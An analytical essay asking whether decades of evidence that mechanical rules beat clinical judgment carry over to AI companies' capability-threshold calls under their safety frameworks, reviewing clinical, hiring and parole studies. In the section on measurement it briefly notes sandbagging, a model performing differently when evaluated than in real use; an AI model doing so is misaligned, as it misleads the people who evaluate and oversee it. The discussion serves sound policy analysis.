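# Does the evidence for mechanical decision rules carry over to AI risk-threshold decisions?

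## Mechanical rules, AI threshold calls and what would have to carry over

A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that turns given inputs into a prediction or decision the same way every time. For decades psychologists have compared such rules with the judgment of clinicians, recruiters and judges, and the rules have usually done as well or better. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems now apply a related idea to their own products. They publish policies, called safety frameworks, that set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. For each important new model, people at the company then decide whether it has crossed a threshold. This threshold call can delay a release or halt a model's development. If they wrongly decide that a model hasn't crossed one, anyone with an account can get serious help with weapons or cyberattacks.

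Whether the older research has any bearing on threshold calls depends on why rules did well in the places where researchers tested them.

### Rules and judgment

The Apgar score for newborns is a mechanical rule that most hospitals use. A midwife or doctor rates the baby 0, 1 or 2 on heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then adds the five numbers. Two midwives who give the same ratings must get the same total. With holistic judgment, a midwife would instead look the baby over and form an overall impression, combining the evidence in her head without a fixed procedure. The older literature calls this clinical judgment, even outside clinical settings.

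*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) uses the Apgar score as its example and clears up two common misunderstandings. First, holistic judgment includes more than gut feeling. A manager who can carefully explain a choice has still judged holistically if they weighed the reasons in their head. Second, a mechanical rule can still rely on experts. A midwife's subjective impression of muscle tone enters the Apgar score as a number, and the rule governs only how the numbers combine.

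The formula can be very simple. In the tutorial's hiring example, a candidate scores 4 out of 5 on cognitive ability, 5 on conscientiousness, 3 on biographical data and 3 in a structured interview. With equal weights the total is 15. If the employer counts ability and the interview double, it is 22. Among the example's five invented candidates, this change swaps third and fourth place but doesn't change the winner. Fitting the weights statistically would require a record of how earlier hires turned out. Equal weights can be used without one, provided each score rises with the outcome and with the other scores. They often predict almost as well as fitted weights, especially when the fitted weights are based on no more than about 200 people.

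Meijer and colleagues consider consistency the most important advantage of a rule. A rule gives the same piece of evidence the same weight in every case, which people find hard to do unaided. Decision-makers lose some of that consistency when they override the rule, meaning they depart from what it recommends, and Meijer and colleagues report that overrides tend to make predictions worse.

### Four claims in one slogan

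"Rules beat judgment" runs together four pieces of advice that can succeed or fail separately.

1. Combine the evidence by formula, as the Apgar score does.
2. Fix the criteria before seeing the case. An employer writes down what good performance in the job means, and which evidence will count, before reading an application.
3. Have raters score separate parts independently. Several interviewers each rate the candidate on named traits, and the employer averages their ratings before anyone forms a view of the whole.
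4. Attach a consequence that follows automatically. An applicant below the pass mark does not get in, and no committee meets to discuss it.

An organisation can adopt any of these without the rest. For example, a hiring panel can fix its criteria in advance and then weigh them holistically, and a board can decide holistically that a line has been crossed but be bound to a response it fixed in advance. Precommitment can refer to fixing either the criteria or the consequence of meeting them, as long as this happens before anyone knows the case.

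The distinction matters because the many comparisons that Meijer and colleagues summarise concern ways of combining information, so they bear directly on formulas. They do not show that an automatic consequence is wise, or that fixing criteria in advance helps a panel that then weighs them by judgement. AI safety frameworks rely mostly on precommitment and hardly at all on formulas.

### How a company makes a threshold call

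The procedure is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which begins with a written threshold. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed. The next level, "Critical", includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.

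Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. The tests measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, with questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for deeper work, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or assessments by outsiders.

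The committee reaches its finding through what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. A committee of the board of directors can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be adequate, its written instruction is to "halt further development".

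The criterion here is fixed in advance and has a consequence attached, as two of the four pieces of advice recommend. There is no formula for turning test scores into an answer and no procedure for committee members to rate parts of the evidence separately, which the other two recommend.

The indicative thresholds come closest to a mechanical rule, and they work mainly in one direction. If a model scores below them, the committee may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A test used this way is called a rule-out test. A high score proves much less, because a model that answers questions about laboratory work well may still be unable to get a novice through it. Tests also become saturated as models improve, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to show they lack an ability. The most rule-like part of the procedure therefore stops being useful just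 as models become worrying, and the committee has to rely on judgment.

Even the consequence of a threshold call is less automatic than it looks. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, though only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and OpenAI announces it publicly. OpenAI can also change the framework itself. In August 2026, when it had a possible Critical model, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

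Other developers combine written rules and judgment in much the same way. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning evaluations" and set alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google's name for its main capability thresholds. An alert leads to further analysis and a response plan. If the analysts find that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

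Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits to even less about method. The company explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold. Its own experts argue the case in a Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. One threshold, on the automation of AI research, does contain numbers. A model can meet it if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain in effective scale brings roughly an 81-fold gain. But somebody must still judge whether automation plausibly caused the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.

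METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Most of the thresholds are verbal descriptions of what a model could do or help someone do. METR singles out two developers, xAI and Magic, as exceptions that heavily emphasize quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still at an early stage. Companies therefore usually commit in advance to a verbal description, and people judge holistically whether a model meets it.

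Regulators and companies can use a more mechanical threshold, acting when the computing power used to train a model passes a fixed figure. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society about 98 statements on thresholds. Some praised compute thresholds as easy to measure and possible for outsiders to check, while others thought developers could game them. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Applying a threshold with perfect consistency is of limited use when what it measures is only loosely connected to the danger.

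### Five differences from the clinic, the office and the court

Researchers can get thousands of comparable decisions from an admissions office or a court, but AI threshold calls are rare. A company makes one when it has a model that might cross a threshold, and even fewer models actually cross one. Astra, the subject of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* in September 2026, was the first model the company had designated Critical. A handful of cases is too few to fit reliable weights or to find out which of two decision procedures works better.

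AI risk thresholds concern events that have no precedent. OpenAI defines its Critical level by threats with "no ready precedent" and accepts that safeguards may have to prevent harms that have never occurred. A parole board can start from a base rate, which is how often the predicted event occurs in the whole group being judged, such as the share of released prisoners who reoffend. A company judging whether its model could help cause a pandemic has no such figure.

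Companies rarely get outcome feedback on threshold calls, meaning they rarely learn afterwards whether a call was right. If a company declares a threshold crossed, adds safeguards and sees no attack, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. If it declares the threshold not crossed and sees no attack, the call may have been correct, or perhaps nobody competent tried. Companies do learn about narrower matters. Google monitors for incidents after release, and OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and techniques may draw out more. Later work can show that a test understated an ability, but it will seldom show whether that ability would have led to a catastrophe.

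AI threshold decisions also rely on measurements that are hard to validate. Validity is how well a measure or judgment tracks the thing it should predict, and researchers often express it as a correlation. An employer can estimate the validity of a hiring test by comparing scores with later job performance, but nobody can compare a model's scores on a biology test with an attack that has not happened. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions, as a problem that still needs research. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy's update page that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

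Last, the people who decide have a stake in the answer. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without them. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below one. Precommitment can make this problem worse, although it looks like the natural remedy, because a decision-maker can avoid a heavy automatic consequence by not finding that a threshold has been crossed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe how Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company this incentive by attaching very costly safeguards, or even a pause, to its higher thresholds. Anthropic cited the incentive among its reasons for rewriting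 the policy in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause.

These differences are matters of degree. Meijer and colleagues point out that feedback in hiring is also often missing, late or partial, yet they conclude that formulas generally do at least as well as holistic judgment there. So a lack of good feedback is not enough on its own to disqualify a rule.

### A test for transfer

A difference between two settings matters only if it affects the reason a finding held in the first. To test each finding, we therefore identify why the rule did better, then check whether that reason depends on a condition that AI threshold decisions lack.

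A formula may predict better than experts because statisticians fitted its weights to thousands of known outcomes. That advantage depends on outcome feedback and a large number of cases, and AI companies have neither. The formula may also do better because it gives the same evidence the same weight every time. This benefit requires no record of outcomes, so a company could have it with its first model, but every input must carry some information and point in the right direction. A saturated test carries almost no information, because when every new model gets nearly full marks, adding the score to a total raises all the totals by about the same amount and doesn't help tell the models apart.

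Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, Meijer and colleagues explain that skilled intuition rests on recognition, which develops only where the environment is regular enough to be predictable and people can learn from it. Threshold calls offer little regularity and little chance to learn. The missing feedback that would severely weaken a fitted formula also deprives experts of the experience that would make their holistic judgment trustworthy, so the comparison between them depends on which loses more.

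The answer may differ for each of the four pieces of advice. An automatic consequence is useful because it constrains people who would like to decide otherwise, so a conflict of interest strengthens the case for it. Poor measurement weakens that case, since a bad test can stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Clinical prediction is a good place to start separating these factors, because researchers there could compare the formula's and the clinician's predictions with what later happened to the same patients.

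## Clinical prediction: formulas against clinicians

In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the nearly factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to the highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an anal or an oral character. Wittman weighted the items by judgment, based on the importance earlier studies had given them. The psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference before treatment began, and the therapy staff met after treatment ended to grade how each patient had done.

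*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reprints the results. For patients who went into remission, the scale was right 90% of the time and the psychiatrists 52%. For those who did not improve at all, the figures were 85% and 49%. Over all 343 patients, the rates work out to roughly 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists.

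The scale's items were the sort of impressions psychiatrists formed every day, and Wittman had not fitted the weights to these patients, so the scale's advantage most likely came from how it combined the impressions. Grove and Meehl also suspect that the staff's earlier predictions influenced their judgments of the outcomes. That would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were, yet the scale still outperformed them by a wide margin.

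### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison requires both methods to predict the same cases, because a method that can skip the hard ones will look more accurate than it is. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess counted favourable and unfavourable factors in the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees, and three prison psychiatrists gave their own opinions. The count produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left a sizable share undecided. When only the clinicians could reserve judgment, Grove and Meehl excluded the comparison from their set of studies unless they could treat "maybe" as a prediction halfway between yes and no.

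The formula must also have no more information than the clinician. In most of the studies it had less. Sarbin (1943) gave college counsellors a student's aptitude score and school grades, plus interest and personality tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview, and asked them to predict first-year grades. The equation used only the aptitude score and school grades. It did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. With this design, a win for the clinician would be weak evidence, since the extra information might explain it, but a tie or a win for the formula is still valid.

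Finally, accuracy can be compared only when someone knows the outcome. Researchers eventually learned the outcome for every task in this literature, but the clinicians often did not. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) point out in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that physicians often never learn whether they were right, because patients don't come back, other doctors take over or the diagnosis stays uncertain. The studies therefore provide considerable evidence about judges who lack outcome feedback, but none about questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

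### What the comparisons found

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 such studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later reported that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, though Meehl had at first scored one study for the clinicians because the study contained a statistical error. The book annoyed many clinicians and led to decades of further comparisons.

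*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the gap was equivalent to at least 60% accuracy against 50%. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the remaining 64 were ties. In other analyses of the same studies, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of them and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

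*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) covered only mental health practitioners, in 67 studies spread over 56 years. It reports "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods overall. In the most stringent group of studies, which supplied 48 of the 92 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

The 136 studies covered predictions of medical and psychiatric diagnoses, patients' responses to treatment, violence, parole violations, adjustment to prison or the army, success in training and at work, business failures and football results. The judges ranged from people with no experience to medical subspecialists, but neither experience nor training made much difference to how well they did against the formula. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula had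 nothing obvious in common, although Grove and Meehl had hoped to find an area where clinicians reliably did better.

Formulas and clinicians tied in nearly half the studies, and how to count those ties depends on how much the expense of making the decision matters. Grove and Meehl count them in favor of the formula because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. That difference matters for a hospital with thousands of patients, but it matters little for a company deciding once or twice a year whether a model is dangerous, because the expense of a week of committee time is tiny compared with the harm from a wrong answer. On accuracy alone, formulas rarely do worse than clinicians and often do moderately better.

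### Why consistency helps

Grove and Meehl explain the result by saying that people give evidence the wrong weights and then apply those weights inconsistently. Nobody expects a supermarket cashier to estimate the bill by looking at the trolley. Grove and Meehl also argue that predicting from a theory requires a fairly complete theory, access to its variables and instruments that measure them accurately. Astronomy meets these conditions, but they think no social science meets any of them. This is their answer to clinicians who might say that they do more than add up evidence, because they build a theory of the individual patient and predict from that.

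A small calculation shows how much steadiness alone is worth. Suppose three predictors each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another. Put all three on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1, and add them up with equal weights. The correlation between the sum and the outcome is their covariance divided by their standard deviations:

- The covariance is 0.3 three times over, or 0.9.
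- The variance of the sum is 3 for the predictors themselves plus 6 × 0.2 for the links between them, or 4.2. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.05.
- The outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is 0.9 ÷ 2.05, or 0.44.

A judge who sees the same three predictors might also weight them equally on average, but inconsistently, because she is tired on some days or still thinking about the previous case. If her ratings correlate 0.7 with the equal-weight sum and the rest is random error, their correlation with the outcome is 0.7 × 0.44, or 0.31, which is barely better than using one predictor alone.

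She can recover most of the loss without a formula by averaging her ratings with her colleagues'. If five judges like her make independent errors, the errors largely cancel in the average, which correlates about 0.91 with the sum and therefore 0.40 with the outcome.

None of these gains requires outcome feedback, but consistency only multiplies whatever validity the predictors have. If they have none, the formula and the judge both have zero validity. If all three predictors point the wrong way, the formula's validity is −0.44 and the judge's is only −0.31, because her random error makes her follow them less closely. Someone who never sees outcomes can't tell from the ratings whether the predictors are valid, useless or pointing the wrong way.

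### Adding up without fitted weights

The calculation used equal weights, which often do almost as well as fitted ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) brought together five tasks in which researchers had tried different ways of weighting the same evidence. One was telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Three were about graduate students in psychology, and the fifth was a laboratory experiment in which people judged ellipses.

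The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for the patients and the students. A "model of the judge" is a formula that imitates a judge's own past ratings. For the random weights, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan chose only the direction of each predictor and drew the size of its weight at random, 10,000 times for each task. The last column gives the correlation for weights fitted to known outcomes and then tested on new cases.

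| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison, and in the student tasks they also beat the fitted weights. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for each predictor. The psychiatric data had 861 patients for 11 questionnaire scores, or about 78 patients per score, and there the fitted weights did best by a wide margin. So outcome data are worth having when there are enough of them. The faculty-rating comparison is less reliable because the admissions committee's figure of 0.19 comes from only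 23 students.

Surprisingly, the random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, which suggests that the judges' sense of how much each item should count added little. The judges did contribute their knowledge of which items to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information but poor at combining it.

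Choosing the items can matter more than weighting them. In the psychiatric task, equal weights on all 11 scores reached 0.34. A formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44, close to the best that any weighting of all 11 could achieve.

Predictors also have to be on a common scale before anyone adds them, or the one with the biggest numbers dominates the total. That may be why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than fitted formulas, a result that is otherwise hard to reconcile with Dawes.

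Dawes recommends equal weights even when nobody can measure the outcome. His example is from 1974, when the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet and identified three criteria: stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on these criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

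Nobody needed shooting records to build that rule, but the evidence that the new bullet was better consisted of the experts' ratings. If they misunderstood what a bullet does on impact, their mistake carried over into the formula's result. The procedure settled a political argument in an orderly way and made clear who was responsible for which judgment. A company with no outcome data could get the same benefits, but they aren't evidence that the rule is accurate.

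### Models of the judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) proposes a way to improve a judge's predictions without collecting outcomes. Goldberg's example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has learned something from experience but rarely finds out what happened to a caller. The judge rates a batch of cases described in numbers, and the researcher fits an equation that predicts the ratings from those numbers. The equation then replaces the judge, applying the judge's average policy without the day-to-day inconsistency.

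Goldberg tried this on 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated all 861 psychiatric patients. The underlying theory splits a judge's accuracy into parts, including how closely the judge's policy matches the best linear policy (0.68 for the typical psychologist) and how well any linear equation can predict the diagnosis (0.46). Multiplying these two gives a predicted accuracy of 0.31 for the model of the judge, which matched the actual result. The psychologist's own accuracy must also be multiplied by consistency, 0.77, which lowers it to 0.24. The typical psychologist also used some valid patterns that a linear equation misses, which raised the final accuracy to 0.28.

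So the model was better by 0.03. Dawes counts 26 of the 29 psychologists as doing worse than their own models, so the finding is fairly dependable, though small. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists helped more, reaching 0.35. Modelling that average brought no further gain, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. An organisation that can get several independent ratings of each case has less to gain from an equation.

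Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, checked how general this is. They gathered 52 judgment tasks from 35 studies and excluded studies in which the judges received feedback, reasoning that people rarely get feedback at work. Their analysis is therefore the closest match in this literature to a judge who never sees outcomes. The models outperformed the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07.

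The gain was 0.12 for novices, mostly students, and 0.03 for experts. In medicine it was about zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann are cautious about the gap between experts and novices. They get a much larger average gain, 0.23, when they correct a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar flaws. The corrected figure estimates how judges and models would compare without that error, so it is a less reliable guide to what an organisation would gain by using a model. For experts working with the measurements they have, it seems safer to expect a small improvement.

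One case in their collection shows how the method can fail. Einhorn (1972) asked three pathologists to examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, code nine features of each and then rate the overall severity. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. Dawes reports that the severity ratings had essentially no relation to survival time. But the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival time when Einhorn used them in an equation fitted to the data.

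Kaufmann and Wittmann list a change of −0.01 when the equation is fitted to the doctors' severity ratings instead. The doctors could see the relevant features, but their way of combining them was worthless, and applying it consistently did not help. Without the survival records, a hospital could have built a model of its pathologists, found it perfectly reliable and in line with expert opinion, and put it to use.

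We can build a rule without outcome data and still not know whether it works. Goldberg proposed modeling judges for settings where outcomes are missing, but he had to test the method where they were known. He reasoned that if judges don't beat their models where we can check, it is fair to assume they don't where we can't. That seems right, because random error makes a judge less accurate whether or not anyone later learns the outcome. But this only supports preferring the model to the judge, and doesn't show that either can be trusted.

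### The broken leg

Even people who favour formulas allow an exception, which Meehl described in 1954. In his example, an equation gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that Professor X has broken a leg and is immobilised in a hip cast, it would be absurd to stick with 0.84.

Every override feels like a broken-leg case to the person making it, but Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to show that most overrides can't be. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80. They are right or wrong together on those 80, so any difference in their totals must come from the other 20. If the clinician is right on 12 of the 20 and the formula on 8, the clinician gets four more right overall. In the studies, clinicians almost never get more right than the formula, so they can't usually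 be right when they disagree with it.

That argument is good, but it covers less than Grove and Meehl sometimes suggest. In a tied study the disagreements must have split about evenly, and there were as many ties as wins for the formula. Many disagreements also come from the clinician weighing the same facts inconsistently, as Grove and Meehl point out, rather than from a deliberate override. Clinicians might have good instincts about the rare special case and lose that advantage by being inconsistent everywhere else. If so, the best policy would be to follow the formula and depart from it only for something as plain as a hip cast. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

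Someone who never sees outcomes can't tally which overrides turned out well, but they can check whether a reason for overriding resembles the broken leg. The broken leg is convincing because anyone can see the cast, and nobody disputes that a person immobilised in one will stay at home. Both conditions can be checked without knowing the outcome. Suppose an AI company gets a low score on a hacking test and then discovers that a faulty connection had cut the model off from the target computer. The company should disregard the score, because the faulty connection is equivalent to a broken leg. A committee member's feeling that the model lacks real talent for hacking would not justify an override, however experienced the member is.

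### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Some experts do have remarkable intuition. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when such intuition can be trusted. Kahneman and Klein came from rival traditions, Kahneman from research on bias and error and Klein from research on how experienced people decide in the field. They largely agreed that reliable intuition requires a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities.

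Two of the tasks in Dawes's collection illustrate both conditions. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. A fixed formula determined the value, and the experimenters gave the right answer after every trial. The average judge's estimates correlated 0.84 with the truth, far above anything in the clinical tasks, though equal weights did better, at 0.97. In the psychiatric task the best linear equation reached only 0.46, so there was much less regularity to find. Feedback is necessary for this kind of skill, but when Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback on the psychiatric task over 861 trials, they still did far worse than a simple equal-weight formula.

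Outcome feedback can also mislead. Dawes describes a waiter who decides that a table will tip badly, gives it poor service and gets a small tip. The only feedback the waiter receives confirms the original hunch. When a prediction changes how people act, it can help bring about the predicted outcome, and years of experience may then increase confidence more than skill.

A judge who never sees outcomes fails Kahneman and Klein's second condition and will have trouble even establishing the first. That is a reason to discount the judge's overall impression, but not to discard everything the judge knows. The tasks in Dawes's table suggest that experts are most useful for choosing what to measure and saying whether each measurement should raise or lower the prediction. People can sometimes know that direction from theory or from similar problems. For example, it is hard to see how being better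 at troubleshooting laboratory work could make an AI system less able to help someone make a weapon. But neither equal weights nor a model of the judge can establish how much better the system would have to be before its help became dangerous, because both methods only rank cases. Setting that threshold requires at least a few cases with known outcomes, or some other argument for drawing the line there.

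## Hiring: scoring formulas and criteria fixed in advance

Employers must decide what makes a good police chief or call-centre worker before they can predict which applicant will become one, whereas hospitals already agree that remission is a good outcome. Hiring managers can combine the evidence about applicants inconsistently, as clinicians do with patients, or they can change their idea of the job to suit an applicant they already prefer. A formula helps with the first problem, and employers can fix their criteria in advance to guard against the second, but the evidence for the formula is much stronger.

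### The same applicants, judged two ways

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies containing 25 samples of workers or students. Each study combined information about applicants by formula and by human judgment, then checked both against the same later outcome. With one partial exception, the formula had no information that the judges lacked. The judges often had more information, and they were experts who knew the job and the organisation. Kuncel and colleagues excluded formulas whose designers had picked the predictors after seeing which ones correlated with the outcome, since that would have given the formula an unfair advantage.

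Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. In one sample of 35 workers, a fitted formula correlated 0.78 with job performance, but employers should not expect a correlation that high with new applicants. The table therefore gives two corrected correlations for the formula. The first assumes that the employer has enough data to find the best possible weights. The second estimates how well the weights fitted to the existing sample would predict the performance of the next batch of applicants.

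| Outcome | Samples | Formula, best weights | Formula, next applicants | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues report that the formula improves the prediction of job performance by more than 50%. The correlation with performance rises from 0.28 for judgment to 0.44 for the formula, a gain of 57%. On the stricter estimate, the gain is 43%, and the formula has no advantage for two of the five outcomes, but judgment doesn't predict any of the five better. Before the corrections, the judges did better in only one of the 25 samples, where faculty ratings of 38 graduate students correlated 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

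Suppose an employer hires the 30% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, and performance rises steadily with the score. With a correlation of 0.44, the average hire performs about 0.51 standard deviations better than the average applicant. The advantage falls to about 0.46 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.40, and to 0.32 with a correlation of 0.28.

For an organisation with no record of outcomes, the most useful samples are those whose formulas had no fitted weights. In five of the nine job-performance samples, the formula was an equal-weight sum or average of the scores, and it beat the judges in all five, with an average correlation of 0.33 against 0.23. The comparison is a little rough, because in two of the five the judges rated fewer people than the formula did. Still, most of the formula's advantage seems to remain without outcome data, provided someone already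 knows which scores are worth including.

Kuncel and colleagues think the most likely cause is inconsistency, which can waste much of the evidence's value, as the calculation in the previous section showed. They expect few employers to decide by formula alone. In a 1987 survey, only 2% of people who assessed individual candidates used purely mechanical methods, though close to half mixed formulas with judgment. For everyone else, they think averaging several raters' judgments is the most promising improvement. They also suggest starting from the formula's score, allowing only limited adjustments and writing down the reason for each one.

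They also suggest that employers with few cases take the weights from published research or have several experts set them. For rare and complex jobs, the experts could make specific, checkable predictions about how a candidate will behave, so that a record builds up even with few hires. Nobody had tested this last idea in hiring when they proposed it, but it would suit a company that makes one or two threshold decisions a year. Its staff might predict whether outside testers will get a model to complete a particular hacking task within a month.

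Kuncel and colleagues respond to the common objection that formulas can't keep up with changing jobs by arguing that jobs have changed very little. They note that researchers in the 1990s described managers' work much as others had in 1951. They also cite Dawes's finding that the exact weights matter little as long as each predictor is weighted in the right direction. The stability of jobs doesn't help an AI company, whose tests can saturate within a few models. Dawes's finding helps more, but the company would still have to keep replacing the tests in its formula.

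### When the outcome is someone's opinion

These studies usually measure job performance by a supervisor's rating. A sceptic could therefore say they show only that the formula predicts the supervisor's judgment better than another person's judgment does.

If the problem with supervisors' ratings is random error, the objection is weak. Random error lowers both correlations by the same proportion, so it shrinks the gap between them but can't create one. Kuncel and colleagues give an example in which the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, meaning 60% of their variation reflects real differences between workers. Observed correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 would then correspond to true correlations of 0.32 and 0.39.

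Shared prejudice is a more serious problem. Suppose supervisors overrate confident talkers. Interviewers who also like confident talkers will look more accurate than they are, and a formula fitted to the supervisors' ratings will give weight to confident talk if any of its inputs reflect it. The ratings don't affect the weights in an equal-weight formula, so its five wins are better evidence than the wins of fitted formulas.

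Some evidence suggests that shared impressions inflate the measured accuracy of human judges more than that of formulas. Huck (1974) compared assessors' judgments of two groups of women, 91 white and 35 black, with later measures of how they did. The judgments correlated 0.41 and 0.35 with job performance, but 0.59 and 0.54 with "potential for advancement", which is itself an opinion about a person. The fitted formulas' correlations were only about 0.05 higher for potential than for performance. Perhaps assessors and managers have the same idea of what a promising employee looks like. That could also explain why judgment did about as well as the formula at predicting advancement in the pooled results. The samples are small, though, and the formulas had less room to improve.

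The best reply to the sceptic is an outcome that nobody has to judge. One such outcome is how long a worker stays.

### Managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms as they introduced a test for applicants to the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm, built by matching earlier workers' answers to their later performance, labelled each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the label but could ignore it. The paper's 2017 revision has data on about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers from after testing began.

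Tenure mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations on different dates, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while accounting for differences between places and periods. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired an applicant with a worse colour while one with a better colour went unhired. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has chosen the yellow over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average in the data was 22%.

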